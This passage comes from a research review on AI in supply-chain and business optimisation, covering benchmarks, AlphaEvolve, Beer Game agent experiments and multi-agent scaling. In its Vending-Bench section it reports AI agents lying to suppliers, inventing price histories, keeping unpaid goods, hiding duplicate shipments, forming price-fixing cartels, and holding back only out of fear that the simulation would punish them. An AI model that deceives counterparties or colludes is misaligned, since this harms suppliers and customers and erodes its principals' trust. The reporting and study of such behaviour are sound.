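*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from consulting projects worth $3.68 million in total. Its 31 tasks come from ten industries and keep the clients' original requirements and data, with identifying details removed. An AI agent gets a short brief and the files, and can question a simulated client, which gives facts about the business but doesn't help with the mathematics.

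A hidden program then checks the agent's plans against the client's rules. Breaking one rule in any test case means a score of zero for that task. If the plans pass, their score depends on how they compare with the solution that human experts had delivered and the client had accepted. Each of the eleven language models in the test tried every task five times. These are the results for five of them:

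| Language model | Tasks with workable plans | Quality of workable plans (experts = 100) | Overall score (experts = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | 100.6 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.6% | 100.4 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.4% | 100.0 | 77.4 |
| Hy3 | 45.2% | 96.9 | 43.8 |

When the plans worked, they were about as good as the experts'. Broken rules account for roughly 86 per cent of the gap between Grok 4.6 and the experts. A company would not have the hidden checker, so it might not know which plans to reject. Writing its own checker would take much of the same knowledge as writing the formulation.

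Most of the mistakes were not in programming. Coding and delivery was the largest category of error for only two of the eleven language models. For Claude Opus 5, 43 per cent of errors were in fixed constraints, the category that would include the shop's stockroom.

The agents also asked their questions too early, with 87 to 98 per cent coming before they had written any code for the solver. Later questions led to a confirmed fix more often, about 71 per cent of the time in one case, compared with at most 37 per cent for early ones. Some of that difference is artificial, because many early questions are routine requests for rules, made before there is a problem to fix. But an agent can also ask better questions once it has seen a plan's results. If the plan fills a stockroom, for example, the agent can ask about the room's capacity.

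This is the best evidence here on how well general models set up problems from company data. It is recent, although GPT-6 Astra was not among the eleven models tested. The simulated client makes the job easier than it would be in a real company, because it answers immediately and truthfully from a list of relevant facts that experts prepared. A real warehouse manager might not know the answer, or might have a reason to exaggerate how full the warehouse is.

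### Changing one line of a trusted model

Microsoft has limited the risk by giving the language model a smaller role. Its cloud business uses solvers to decide which supplier's servers go to which data centre, and when. The planners who oversee these decisions are often not optimisation experts, so when a decision puzzled them, they had to ask the engineers, and an answer could take days.

Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, connected a language model to existing optimisation software. A planner can ask what it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. The language model writes the extra constraint, the solver produces a second plan, and the planner gets the difference in cost in plain English. The rest of the engineers' formulation stays the same, so there is less to get wrong. The second plan is used only for comparison, not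 to decide which servers to ship.

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in use. With GPT-4 it was about 90 per cent accurate, and Microsoft estimates that it cut the time planners spent investigating server plans by 23 per cent. A related tool explains changes in the monthly demand plan in minutes, a task that used to take planners about a week. Microsoft reports these time savings but doesn't claim that its server plans improved.

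The same arrangement would suit the gas company when it has to add the hospital's truck-cleaning rule to its routing program. It would help less with a vague request. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether a factory could be used "better". That might mean at lower cost, at higher output or more evenly through the year, and each meaning leads to a different plan.

In July 2025 they wrote that language models could formulate simple supply chain problems but could not reliably formulate a complex industrial one, and that nobody had good tools for validating a complete formulation. The OR-License results suggest that models have become much better at formulating complex problems. Validation has improved less, since that test relied on a checker that experts had written.

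### Programs that respond to prices

A language model could also write a separate program for each department or supplier and let prices coordinate them, but this creates a new way for errors to go unnoticed.

Suppose that, for the two plants sharing 10 units of power, plant B's new program leaves out a handling cost of 4 per unit, so it maximises 16*y* − *y*² instead of 12*y* − *y*². The price search now settles at 8 instead of 6. Plant A gets 6 units, B gets 4, and the company earns 116 instead of 118. Both programs run, and in both, demand for power falls when the price rises, as it should.

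In *OptiLoop*, a paper from Amazon, Xu, Wang and Dinh (2026) tested ways to catch such errors. They had a language model write one party's program from a description, then used prices to coordinate it with a program written by people. A run counted as a success if the final plan came within 0.1 per cent of the joint optimum.

| Method | Plans that reached the joint optimum |
|---|---|
| Language model writes the program | 48% |
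| Also checks that the program runs and gives valid plans | 68.5% |
| Also tries it out in a short round of coordination, and repairs it | 80% |
| Also uses lessons from earlier mistakes | 89% |

The trial round exposes programs that respond the wrong way, for instance by offering less of a product when its price rises. It wouldn't catch plant B's missing cost, but a separate check of the code probably would, because that check looks for costs that are in the data but not in the program.

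With the full method, plans were on average 2 per cent worse than the joint optimum. Some of the savings from joint planning are about that large, such as the 2.4 per cent at Praxair over a reasonable simpler method, so a company could lose most of the benefit of coordination to mistakes in the programs it coordinates. The results come from 40 invented scenarios with only one machine-written program in each, so they are weak evidence about a company with dozens of such programs.

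### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models in a different way. They write a program, see how well it scores, and keep rewriting it.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best ones go into a database that supplies the starting points for the next round. For data-centre scheduling, for example, an evaluator could replay last month's computing jobs and measure how much capacity each scheduling rule leaves idle.

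The results cover a wide range of problems. The table combines figures from Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and its update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

| Problem | What improved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling in Google's data centres | Computing capacity recovered | 0.7% of the worldwide total |
| Chip design | Size of one arithmetic circuit | Unnecessary bits removed |
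| Training the Gemini language models | Speed of one calculation | 23% faster |
| Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | Number of multiplications | 48, beating a method from 1969 |
| More than 50 open problems in mathematics | Best known solution | Matched in about 75%, improved in 20% |
| Power flows in an electricity grid | How often a neural network finds a workable solution | From 14% to over 88% |
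| Routes at FM Logistic | Routing efficiency | 10.4% better |

Google made these claims itself, but several are credible. Anyone can check a method for multiplying matrices, and the scheduling rule had been running in Google's data centres for over a year before the announcement. The 10.4 per cent routing improvement is less impressive than it looks, because it saves a little over 15,000 kilometres a year. That implies routes totalling about 145,000 kilometres a year, which is not much for a logistics company.

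One method handled all of these problems, which is good evidence of breadth but not of joint optimisation, because each problem had its own score. Improving one score a lot may do little for the overall result. In the Gemini case, making one calculation 23 per cent faster cut total training time by 1 per cent, so the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time.

The problems in the table also affect one another. A new chip may change the fastest way to divide up a calculation, and faster training changes the mix of jobs that the data centres have to schedule. Google reports no results from choosing chips, calculations and schedules together.

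*HYPERAGENTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that rewrite their own code, including the part that decides what to rewrite. The agents improved at coding, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. What they learned about improving themselves on papers and robots then helped them improve at grading mathematics. A way of getting better can therefore carry over from one field to another, but this system has the same limitation as the previous one, because its tests scored each field separately.

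AlphaEvolve's method doesn't rule out a joint score. The gas company could write an evaluator that simulates production, storage and trucks for a month and adds up the cost. AlphaEvolve would then search for rules that lower the total, including rules that cross departments. The company could do this now, since the system became generally available in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

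The hard part would be writing the evaluator. Google says it set up most of its mathematics experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out what to reward. Scoring errors can also mislead this kind of search, because it keeps whatever scores highest. If the gas company's simulator left out the size of a customer's tank, AlphaEvolve would probably find a plan that depended on overfilling the tank.

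### Science, where the score arrives slowly

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that systems like AlphaEvolve can work only in the parts of science that have an evaluator. Algorithms and formal proofs qualify because a computer can test them, but a claim that a drug slows a cancer needs an experiment.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, works on questions of that second kind. A researcher sets a goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia. AI agents then propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them by comparing them in pairs. The ranking reflects which hypotheses a language model rates as more convincing. It helps researchers decide what to test first, but only laboratory tests can show whether a drug works, and these can take weeks or months.

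Automated laboratories speed up physical experiments. In the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix and heat powders and measure the products with X-rays, and software uses the results to choose the next recipe. In 2023 the lab's developers reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The lab attempted between three and four targets a day, which is fast for chemistry but much slower than testing programs, since an evaluator that takes one minute per program can score 1,440 a day.

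Other chemists then disputed the results, arguing that the software had misread many of the X-ray measurements and that the lab had not made any new materials. If they are right, the robots worked well but the software scored their output incorrectly, a failure much like the shop's missing stockroom limit.

People also chose the questions in each of these cases. A researcher picked leukaemia, the lab's developers started from a list of target materials, and users of AlphaEvolve decide what its evaluator rewards. A company that wants better joint decisions must likewise choose which costs to count. Its position is also closer to the chemist's than to the mathematician's, because it may not learn for months that a high-scoring delivery plan has lost it a contract.

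## Experiments with AI agents running supply chains and businesses

Language models can also make operating decisions directly, without writing a program for a solver. Researchers have tested this by putting a separate AI agent in charge of each stage of a simulated supply chain, and by giving one agent a small business to run.

### The Beer Game

The usual supply chain test is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise. Jay Forrester developed it in the 1950s to explain swings in production at General Electric, according to Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*.

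Four players form a chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player in the chain, and the factory decides how many to brew. An order takes a week to reach the next player, and delivery takes two more. Keeping a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1 a week. The players all want the lowest total cost, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

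This single change often causes chaos. Suppose each player keeps three weeks' worth of beer in stock or on order, based on the latest order it received. When customers start buying 8 cases, the retailer has to replace those 8 and raise its three-week supply from 12 cases to 24, so it orders 20. The wholesaler assumes orders will stay at 20 and orders 68. The distributor then orders 260, and the factory brews 1,028. Meanwhile, the retailer has gone back to ordering 8, so far too much beer is on its way.

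This growth in order swings from retailer up to factory is called the bullwhip effect. More cautious forecasting reduces it. If each player moves its demand estimate only a quarter of the way towards the latest order, the same four orders are about 11, 16, 25 and 42. If every player keeps a fixed target, the effect disappears, because each one orders exactly what its customer ordered.

### AI agents against students

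In May 2026 Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues published *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, which put language models in all four roles of the game. Each agent read a description of its own stock, unfilled orders and latest delivery, and replied with an order. The researchers ran the game 30 times and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played it in teams. The best set-up's costs in the game were 80 per cent lower than the average student team's.

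That result comes from a 20-week version of the game. The researchers attribute it to Qwen-3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, but their detailed results list the model as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The table shows how three kinds of help changed the cost.

| 20-week game | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without help | $7,093 | $2,142 | $2,080 | $728 |
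| With a budget | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% |
| With current customer demand | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |
| With a reworded goal | −44% | +22% | −15% | +70% |
| With a budget and current demand | not listed | −25% | −49% | −10% |

The budget stopped an agent that had run out of beer from placing an enormous order. To share data, a central agent that could see the whole chain told the others how much customers were buying that week, but left the ordering to them. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's cost by 69 per cent, but newer models did worse with the extra information than with the current week's figure alone.

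Cachon and Fisher's supplier saved an average of 2.2 per cent from shared data, much less than these agents did. One likely reason is that the supplier already followed a good ordering rule, so it had fewer mistakes to correct.

The reworded goal told agents to minimise the weighted average of the costs of unfilled orders and stock, instead of "total costs". The researchers describe its effect on newer models as negligible, but in their detailed results, costs rose substantially for two of the three.

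Changing the model made the largest difference. Supply chain costs were 70 per cent lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, and 82 per cent lower with Llama 4 Maverick than with the larger Llama 3.3 70B. In the 2025 article, the best set-up used Llama 4 Maverick, and its costs were 67 per cent lower than the students'. But the smallest of the newer models did best, so broad ability doesn't seem to guarantee good ordering decisions.

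### Reliability over 25 weeks

The researchers used a longer game to test reliability, because early mistakes have more time to cause trouble. These are the results of 30 runs without any help:

| 25-week game | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
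| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

The paper's text gives the range in the last column as 26 to 45 per cent, but the 52 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick matches the costs and deviations in the table. That model's worst run cost more than twice its average, although customers bought the same amount of beer in every run.

The researchers call this kind of instability "agent bullwhip" when it grows along the chain or over time. The ordinary bullwhip effect is about how much a stage's orders vary from week to week in one game. Agent bullwhip is about how much they vary between repeated runs of the same week, with the same customer demand. The researchers measure its growth from one stage to the next with this ratio:

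$$\Psi_k(t)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_r\bigl(q_{k,t}^{(r)}\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}_r\bigl(q_{k-1,t}^{(r)}\bigr)}$$

Here *q* is the order that stage *k* places in week *t* of run *r*, and stage *k* − 1 is its customer. Var*ᵣ* is the variance across runs, and a ratio above 1 means orders become less predictable as they move up the chain. Suppose in week 15 of four runs the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, while the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. The variances are 0.5 and 8, so the ratio is 16.

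With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's differed a lot, and more so in later weeks. The same pattern appeared when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so changes in demand could not have caused it.

A simplified model in the paper helps to explain how small errors grow. Each stage aims to cover θ weeks of forecast demand, moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way towards the latest order, and makes a random error in its target. The variance from any such error then grows at each later stage by a factor of at least

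$$\Gamma = 1+2\theta\lambda+\frac{2\theta^2\lambda^2}{2-\lambda}$$

With three weeks of cover and λ = 0.25, Γ is about 3.1. If all four stages make errors of the same size, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 45 times that of the retailer's, so a typical error is nearly 7 times as large. These numbers are only a guide, because the model allows negative orders and the real game does not.

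### Why voting didn't help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the orders still varied widely between runs. Using the median answer gave similar results.

They blame how the model makes decisions. It sometimes overreacts to unfilled orders or fails to count beer that is already on the way, and it can repeat the mistake when asked again. Suppose a wholesaler owes 10 cases and has 10 arriving next week. If most answers leave out the delivery, the majority vote results in an order that is too large.

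That can't be the whole explanation, because a mistake the model always makes would affect every run the same way. Close votes probably account for some of the remaining variation. If about half the answers don't account for the delivery, the winning order can change from run to run even with 100 votes, and the later stages magnify the difference.

### Training on whole games

Reinforcement learning worked much better. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games with random customer demand. Training made a decision more likely if it led to lower costs than the same stage's decisions in the same week of other games. One model ran all four stages and learned from their combined experience. During testing, each stage again saw only its own situation.

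| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Average cost | Worst run | Deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| No training, with a budget | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Trained | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

After training, no stage ordered 100 or more cases in any week of any run, even without a budget or shared data. The model was trained on random demand and tested on the standard jump from 4 to 8, so it had learned more than one pattern of sales.

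The researchers also trained four separate models, one for each stage, on that stage's own costs. These models ran up higher costs on average than the untrained model. The researchers conclude that training needs information about the costs of the whole chain. The table's results for the successful model, however, come from a version that scored each decision on the later costs of the stage that made it, which worked best of the four versions they tried. Their wording often suggests that they rewarded this model for reducing the chain's total costs, but they tested rewards of that kind in other versions.

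The clearest difference is therefore that the successful training used one shared model, which learned from every stage's experience. It may have done better because each stage could rely on the others to order in the same way, or because it had four times as many decisions to learn from. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that the reward has to include the whole chain's costs.

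A simple spending limit made the untrained model about as consistent as training did. But the researchers set that limit at twice total customer demand, which a real company wouldn't know in advance. They acknowledge that too loose a limit helps little, and too tight a limit can stop an agent from responding to a real rise in sales.

### What beating students shows

The student average is high because a few teams did very badly, even though the researchers left out one team that ran up costs of $208,920 in the 20-week game. The other 11 teams averaged $3,207, but their median was $1,735. GPT-5 mini without help ran up costs a third below the average, but 7 of the 11 teams had lower costs than it did. The best AI set-up ran up costs of $652, which was 62 per cent below the student median and 6 per cent below the best team's costs.

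The untrained models compared less well with the student teams over 25 weeks. With one extreme team again left out, four of the six student teams had lower costs than the averages for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The best team's cost, $1,582.50, nearly matched Qwen-3 4B's average before training. The trained model did clearly better than any of the teams.

The researchers say that AI agents can outperform human experts. They defend using students by citing earlier studies in which experienced managers got similar results in the Beer Game. But a company would normally compare the agents with its ordering software. A standard method is an order-up-to rule, which orders enough to bring stock, including cases on the way, up to a target level. Clark and Scarf's method can find the best targets for many chains of this kind. The paper uses an order-up-to rule in its theory but never tests the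 agents against one.

A rough calculation suggests that this comparison could be demanding. Suppose each stage starts with 12 cases, receives 4 a week and always orders exactly what its customer ordered, which amounts to a fixed target. When sales rise to 8, the retailer's stock falls by 4 cases a week for the three weeks that a larger delivery takes to arrive. The retailer then has no stock and no unfilled orders, and its total cost is $30. Each stage further up the chain follows the same pattern one week after the stage below it, at costs of $36, $42 and $48. The total is $156, whether the game lasts 20 weeks or 25.

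That is less than a quarter of the cost of the best AI set-up. The comparison isn't exact because the real game may have started with different stock. The rule's result also depends partly on luck, since 12 cases happen to cover this particular jump in sales. If sales had risen to 10, the retailer would have owed customers beer for the rest of the game, so a sensible company would also have a rule for raising its targets. But the cost gap is wide enough that an AI set-up's win over students is little evidence that it would beat ordinary ordering software.

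Long and colleagues (2025) noticed that newer models often applied an order-up-to rule without being told to. Working out a suitable rule from a description of the problem is impressive for a general model. But once it has, a company could put the rule into ordinary software, which would apply it the same way every time.

### Agents that repeat human mistakes

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) included a simple ordering rule in its version of the Beer Game, which based each stage's target on a moving average of recent demand. Customers bought a random number of cases from 0 to 8 each week, and the agents knew this. The rule produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect, although that doesn't prove there was none or that the rule kept costs low.

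The researchers played 32 games of 20 weeks with each set-up of AI agents, using the older models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 and the stronger reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. When all four agents used the same model, order variance rose by 74 to 82 per cent along the supply chain. The stronger models had lower costs and steadier orders overall, but their order variance still rose by about as much along the chain.

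The agents also gave too little weight to beer already on the way, which is a well-known human mistake. If a retailer wants 20 more cases and 12 are due next week, it should order 8. A player who forgets the 12 cases will order 20, and will probably do the same the following week because the shelves are still empty. The researchers estimated how much each agent's orders responded to stock on hand and to beer on order. The two responses should be equal, but in every set-up the agents responded too weakly to beer on order.

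The agents' orders still varied less than people's. In a typical case without shared data, the variance of orders was about 14 when GPT-5 ran every stage, compared with 20 and 31 in two groups of human players.

When the researchers gave a stronger model to only the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that stage's own cost fell but the whole chain's cost rose. They call this self-interested behaviour, but the game rewarded each player for reducing its own cost, so the agent may just have been doing what it was asked. Departments with separate budgets can raise a company's total costs in the same way.

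Letting every agent see the others' stock and unfilled orders reduced the swings, and the chain's cost was lowest when all four agents also used the stronger model. But Long and colleagues had found that stock data often made the bullwhip effect worse. The two groups used different models and patterns of demand, so a company would have to test whether sharing data helps its own agents.

Other human habits appear in language models. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine published experiments on ordering, auctions, queues and forecasts, using models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. In one experiment, people had ordered more stock when they paid for it with their own money than when customers financed it, and the language models did the same.

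In most of the experiments, the models reproduced the main effect that researchers had found in people, but not the range of individual answers. They would therefore be a poor guide to how often real managers place extreme orders. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out reasoning models, but the results with GPT-5 suggest that better reasoning doesn't remove every bias.

### One agent, one vending machine

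Each agent in the Beer Game makes a single decision, but running even a tiny shop involves several that affect one another. A lower price, for instance, sells more cans, so the shop has to order sooner and may need a cheaper supplier.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well an AI agent can run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. A description by Epoch AI, a separate research group, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists the agent's tasks as managing stock, placing orders, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers, paying daily fees and dealing with disruptions. Some suppliers are dishonest, and deliveries can be late. Over the year the agent has to process many millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, so it can easily lose track of earlier decisions.

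The latest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which appeared on 24 September.

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

AI agents have rapidly improved at earning money from vending machines. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, an article from February 2026, reports just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. But newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Opus 5 made only about $250 more than Opus 4.7. That $250 difference is much smaller than the margins of about $1,200 and $2,100 that Andon Labs gives for the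 two averages. Each average comes from only five or six runs.

The leaderboard lists only AI models, so it doesn't show how an experienced shopkeeper would do. It also doesn't compare one general agent with a pricing program and an inventory program working together. That comparison would test more directly whether a business needs a general agent.

### Better earnings, mixed behaviour

Some early failures were simple business mistakes. According to Futurism, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Later models' higher balances suggest that such mistakes have become rarer or less costly.

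Dishonesty has not disappeared in the same way. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers that sent them.

This makes the balances harder to interpret, because the score counts a dollar gained by cheating the same as any other dollar. A real supplier could stop delivering or sue, which would wipe out some of the profit. A company that gave an agent the same objective would have to specify much more than "make money".

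Andon Labs also had the three models compete at one location in four games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them, with an average balance of $10,530. All three models made less than they did alone, but they didn't fix prices.

The earlier Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it sent competitors to expensive suppliers. In May 2026, the newer Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less, according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. It sometimes refused to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it. That motive may not keep it honest in a business where cheating can go unnoticed.

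The bad behaviour then returned with Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In other simulated businesses, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 also began to coordinate prices when they competed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

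Collusion is also a form of coordination. Agents from different companies worked out that they would all earn more by raising prices together, which was close to the best joint outcome for the sellers but not for the customers buying water. The lack of collusion in September is encouraging, but four games with different models aren't enough to establish that the problem has gone.

### Project Vend

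Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried this with real products. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first attempt, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, and at one point it became confused about its identity.

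The second phase went better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models, given the agent customer-tracking software, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Because the models, tools and locations all changed, the improvement doesn't show how much the newer models contributed. Better customer records, for example, would also have helped a person running the first shop.

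The Decoder reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained significant obstacles even after the shop became profitable. An office is an unusual place to test for manipulation, because the customers work for an AI company and many may enjoy trying to fool the agent. A hospital buying oxygen would be less likely to do so for fun, but it could have more money at stake when negotiating and so more reason to mislead the agent.

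The businesses have been small as well. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines, six language models and more than 500 customers. Total sales were just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine before costs. At that size, a bad order wastes a few hundred dollars, and a person can easily step in.

Adding a supervisor agent hasn't reliably prevented bad orders. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal put one agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. The business started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

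## How coordination losses grow with the number of agents

The newspaper kiosk had only two agents, and the second didn't stop the first from wasting money. On other tasks, extra agents help a lot. To find out what makes the difference, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of task, language model and team structure (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025).

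### One agent against a team

They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same instructions and tools, and about the same budget for reasoning, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. A team had to share its budget among its members. There were four types of team:

- separate agents, whose answers a final step joined together without comparing them
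- a lead agent that divided up the task, checked the others' work and combined it
- agents that debated with one another until they agreed
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some direct messages between the others.

The table gives one agent's success rate on five of the six sets of tasks, and the relative change with three types of team.

| Task | One agent | Lead agent | Debate | Separate agents |
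|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

A lead agent raised the success rate in financial analysis from about 35 to 63 per cent but halved it in Minecraft. Across all tasks and team types, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average than a single agent.

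The records of individual runs suggest why. In financial analysis, a single agent worked through news and then company filings, and didn't get far into either. A team could split the news, the filings and the company's operations among agents working in parallel, and a lead agent then combined their findings. To build a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and finished. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third build the wall. The first two agents mostly used up the budget.

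The gas company has work of both kinds. Several agents could read different customers' contracts at the same time, which fits the first view. Its production and delivery schedule is more like the Minecraft task, because each commitment limits the next. For that kind of task, the results favour one system that keeps track of the whole plan. However, the experiments used only general models, so they don't test whether one general agent would beat a production program and a routing program that exchange prices.

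Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that once one agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time, extra agents stop helping, because there is less to gain and coordination still adds overhead. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The finding that extra agents help less on tasks one agent already does well doesn't pass their strictest check. The related finding that does pass is only that teams also tend to do well on such tasks. The rule also has exceptions. Debate helped with office tasks, even though one agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. On the sixth set of tasks, which involved typing commands to a computer, a lead agent cut success by 19 per cent, even though one agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time.

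A weaker model can coordinate a team well, but not dependably. In web research, teams with a weak lead agent and strong workers did better than teams with a strong lead and weak workers, whichever company's models they used. With Anthropic's models, a weak lead and strong workers also beat a team made up entirely of strong models, scoring 42 per cent against 32. But among a further set of mixed teams on the same tasks, those with a lead agent scored on average 12.6 points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

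### Sharing out the budget

Coordination also leaves fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, each a round of thinking and responding. Debating teams averaged 26.1 turns, teams with a lead agent 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. With a total of 4,800 tokens, a single agent has about 670 per turn and a hybrid team about 110.

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* for a team of *n* agents:

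$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

Because the exponent is above 1, doubling the size of a team more than doubles the number of turns. Going from 5 agents to 10 roughly triples it, from 51 to 157. The researchers conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

Their direct tests of team size don't fit that limit very well. The tests used up to nine agents with two of Google's models. The older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when its agents debated. A company could also pay for a larger budget, so the limit may partly depend on price.

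### Mistakes passed from agent to agent

Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for agents that debate and 4.4 times for agents under a lead agent. These figures estimate, from the text of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures create, not how much more often the agents fail. Across all the tasks, a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time and separate agents failed 63 per cent, or 1.18 times as often. Teams with a lead agent failed about as often as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success.

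Checking by a lead agent prevented some mistakes. Single agents left out something they had already established at a rate of 16 to 25 per cent, compared with 8 per cent with a lead agent. But every extra channel between agents is another chance to misread a message or duplicate work. These failures occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in teams with a lead agent and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records from popular frameworks (software kits for building teams of agents) and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Some came from the design of the system, others from agents misunderstanding or ignoring each other, and the rest from poor checking of the result. The systems failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks.

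Those rates are weak evidence about coordination losses. They come from different tests for different frameworks, most of the models are now old, and a failure rate alone doesn't show whether one agent would have done better. Bad design and poor checking can also ruin a single agent's work. Cemri and colleagues redesigned ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, and reported a 15.6 per cent improvement. They suspect that better models alone won't eliminate the many failures that remained.

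Later work using the same 14 categories tends to support them. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, classified more than 1,600 failed runs. The two most common faults were ignoring what another agent had said and wrongly approving a result. Ignored advice was especially common in software repair and much rarer in simulated customer conversations.

*EAIR* (2026) describes how doubts can get lost when agents pass information to each other. GPT-5.6 Sol re-examined 100 of the records that Cemri and colleagues had published and found the same pattern in several frameworks. One agent made a mistake or expressed uncertainty, the message to the next agent left this out, and the next agent treated the claim as a fact or even as independent confirmation. At the gas company, "40 tonnes if the pump is repaired" would become "40 tonnes", and the routing agent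 would send the trucks. The agent bullwhip in the Beer Game, where random variation grew from stage to stage, is a different problem, but both get worse as the chain gets longer.

### More agents or more time to think

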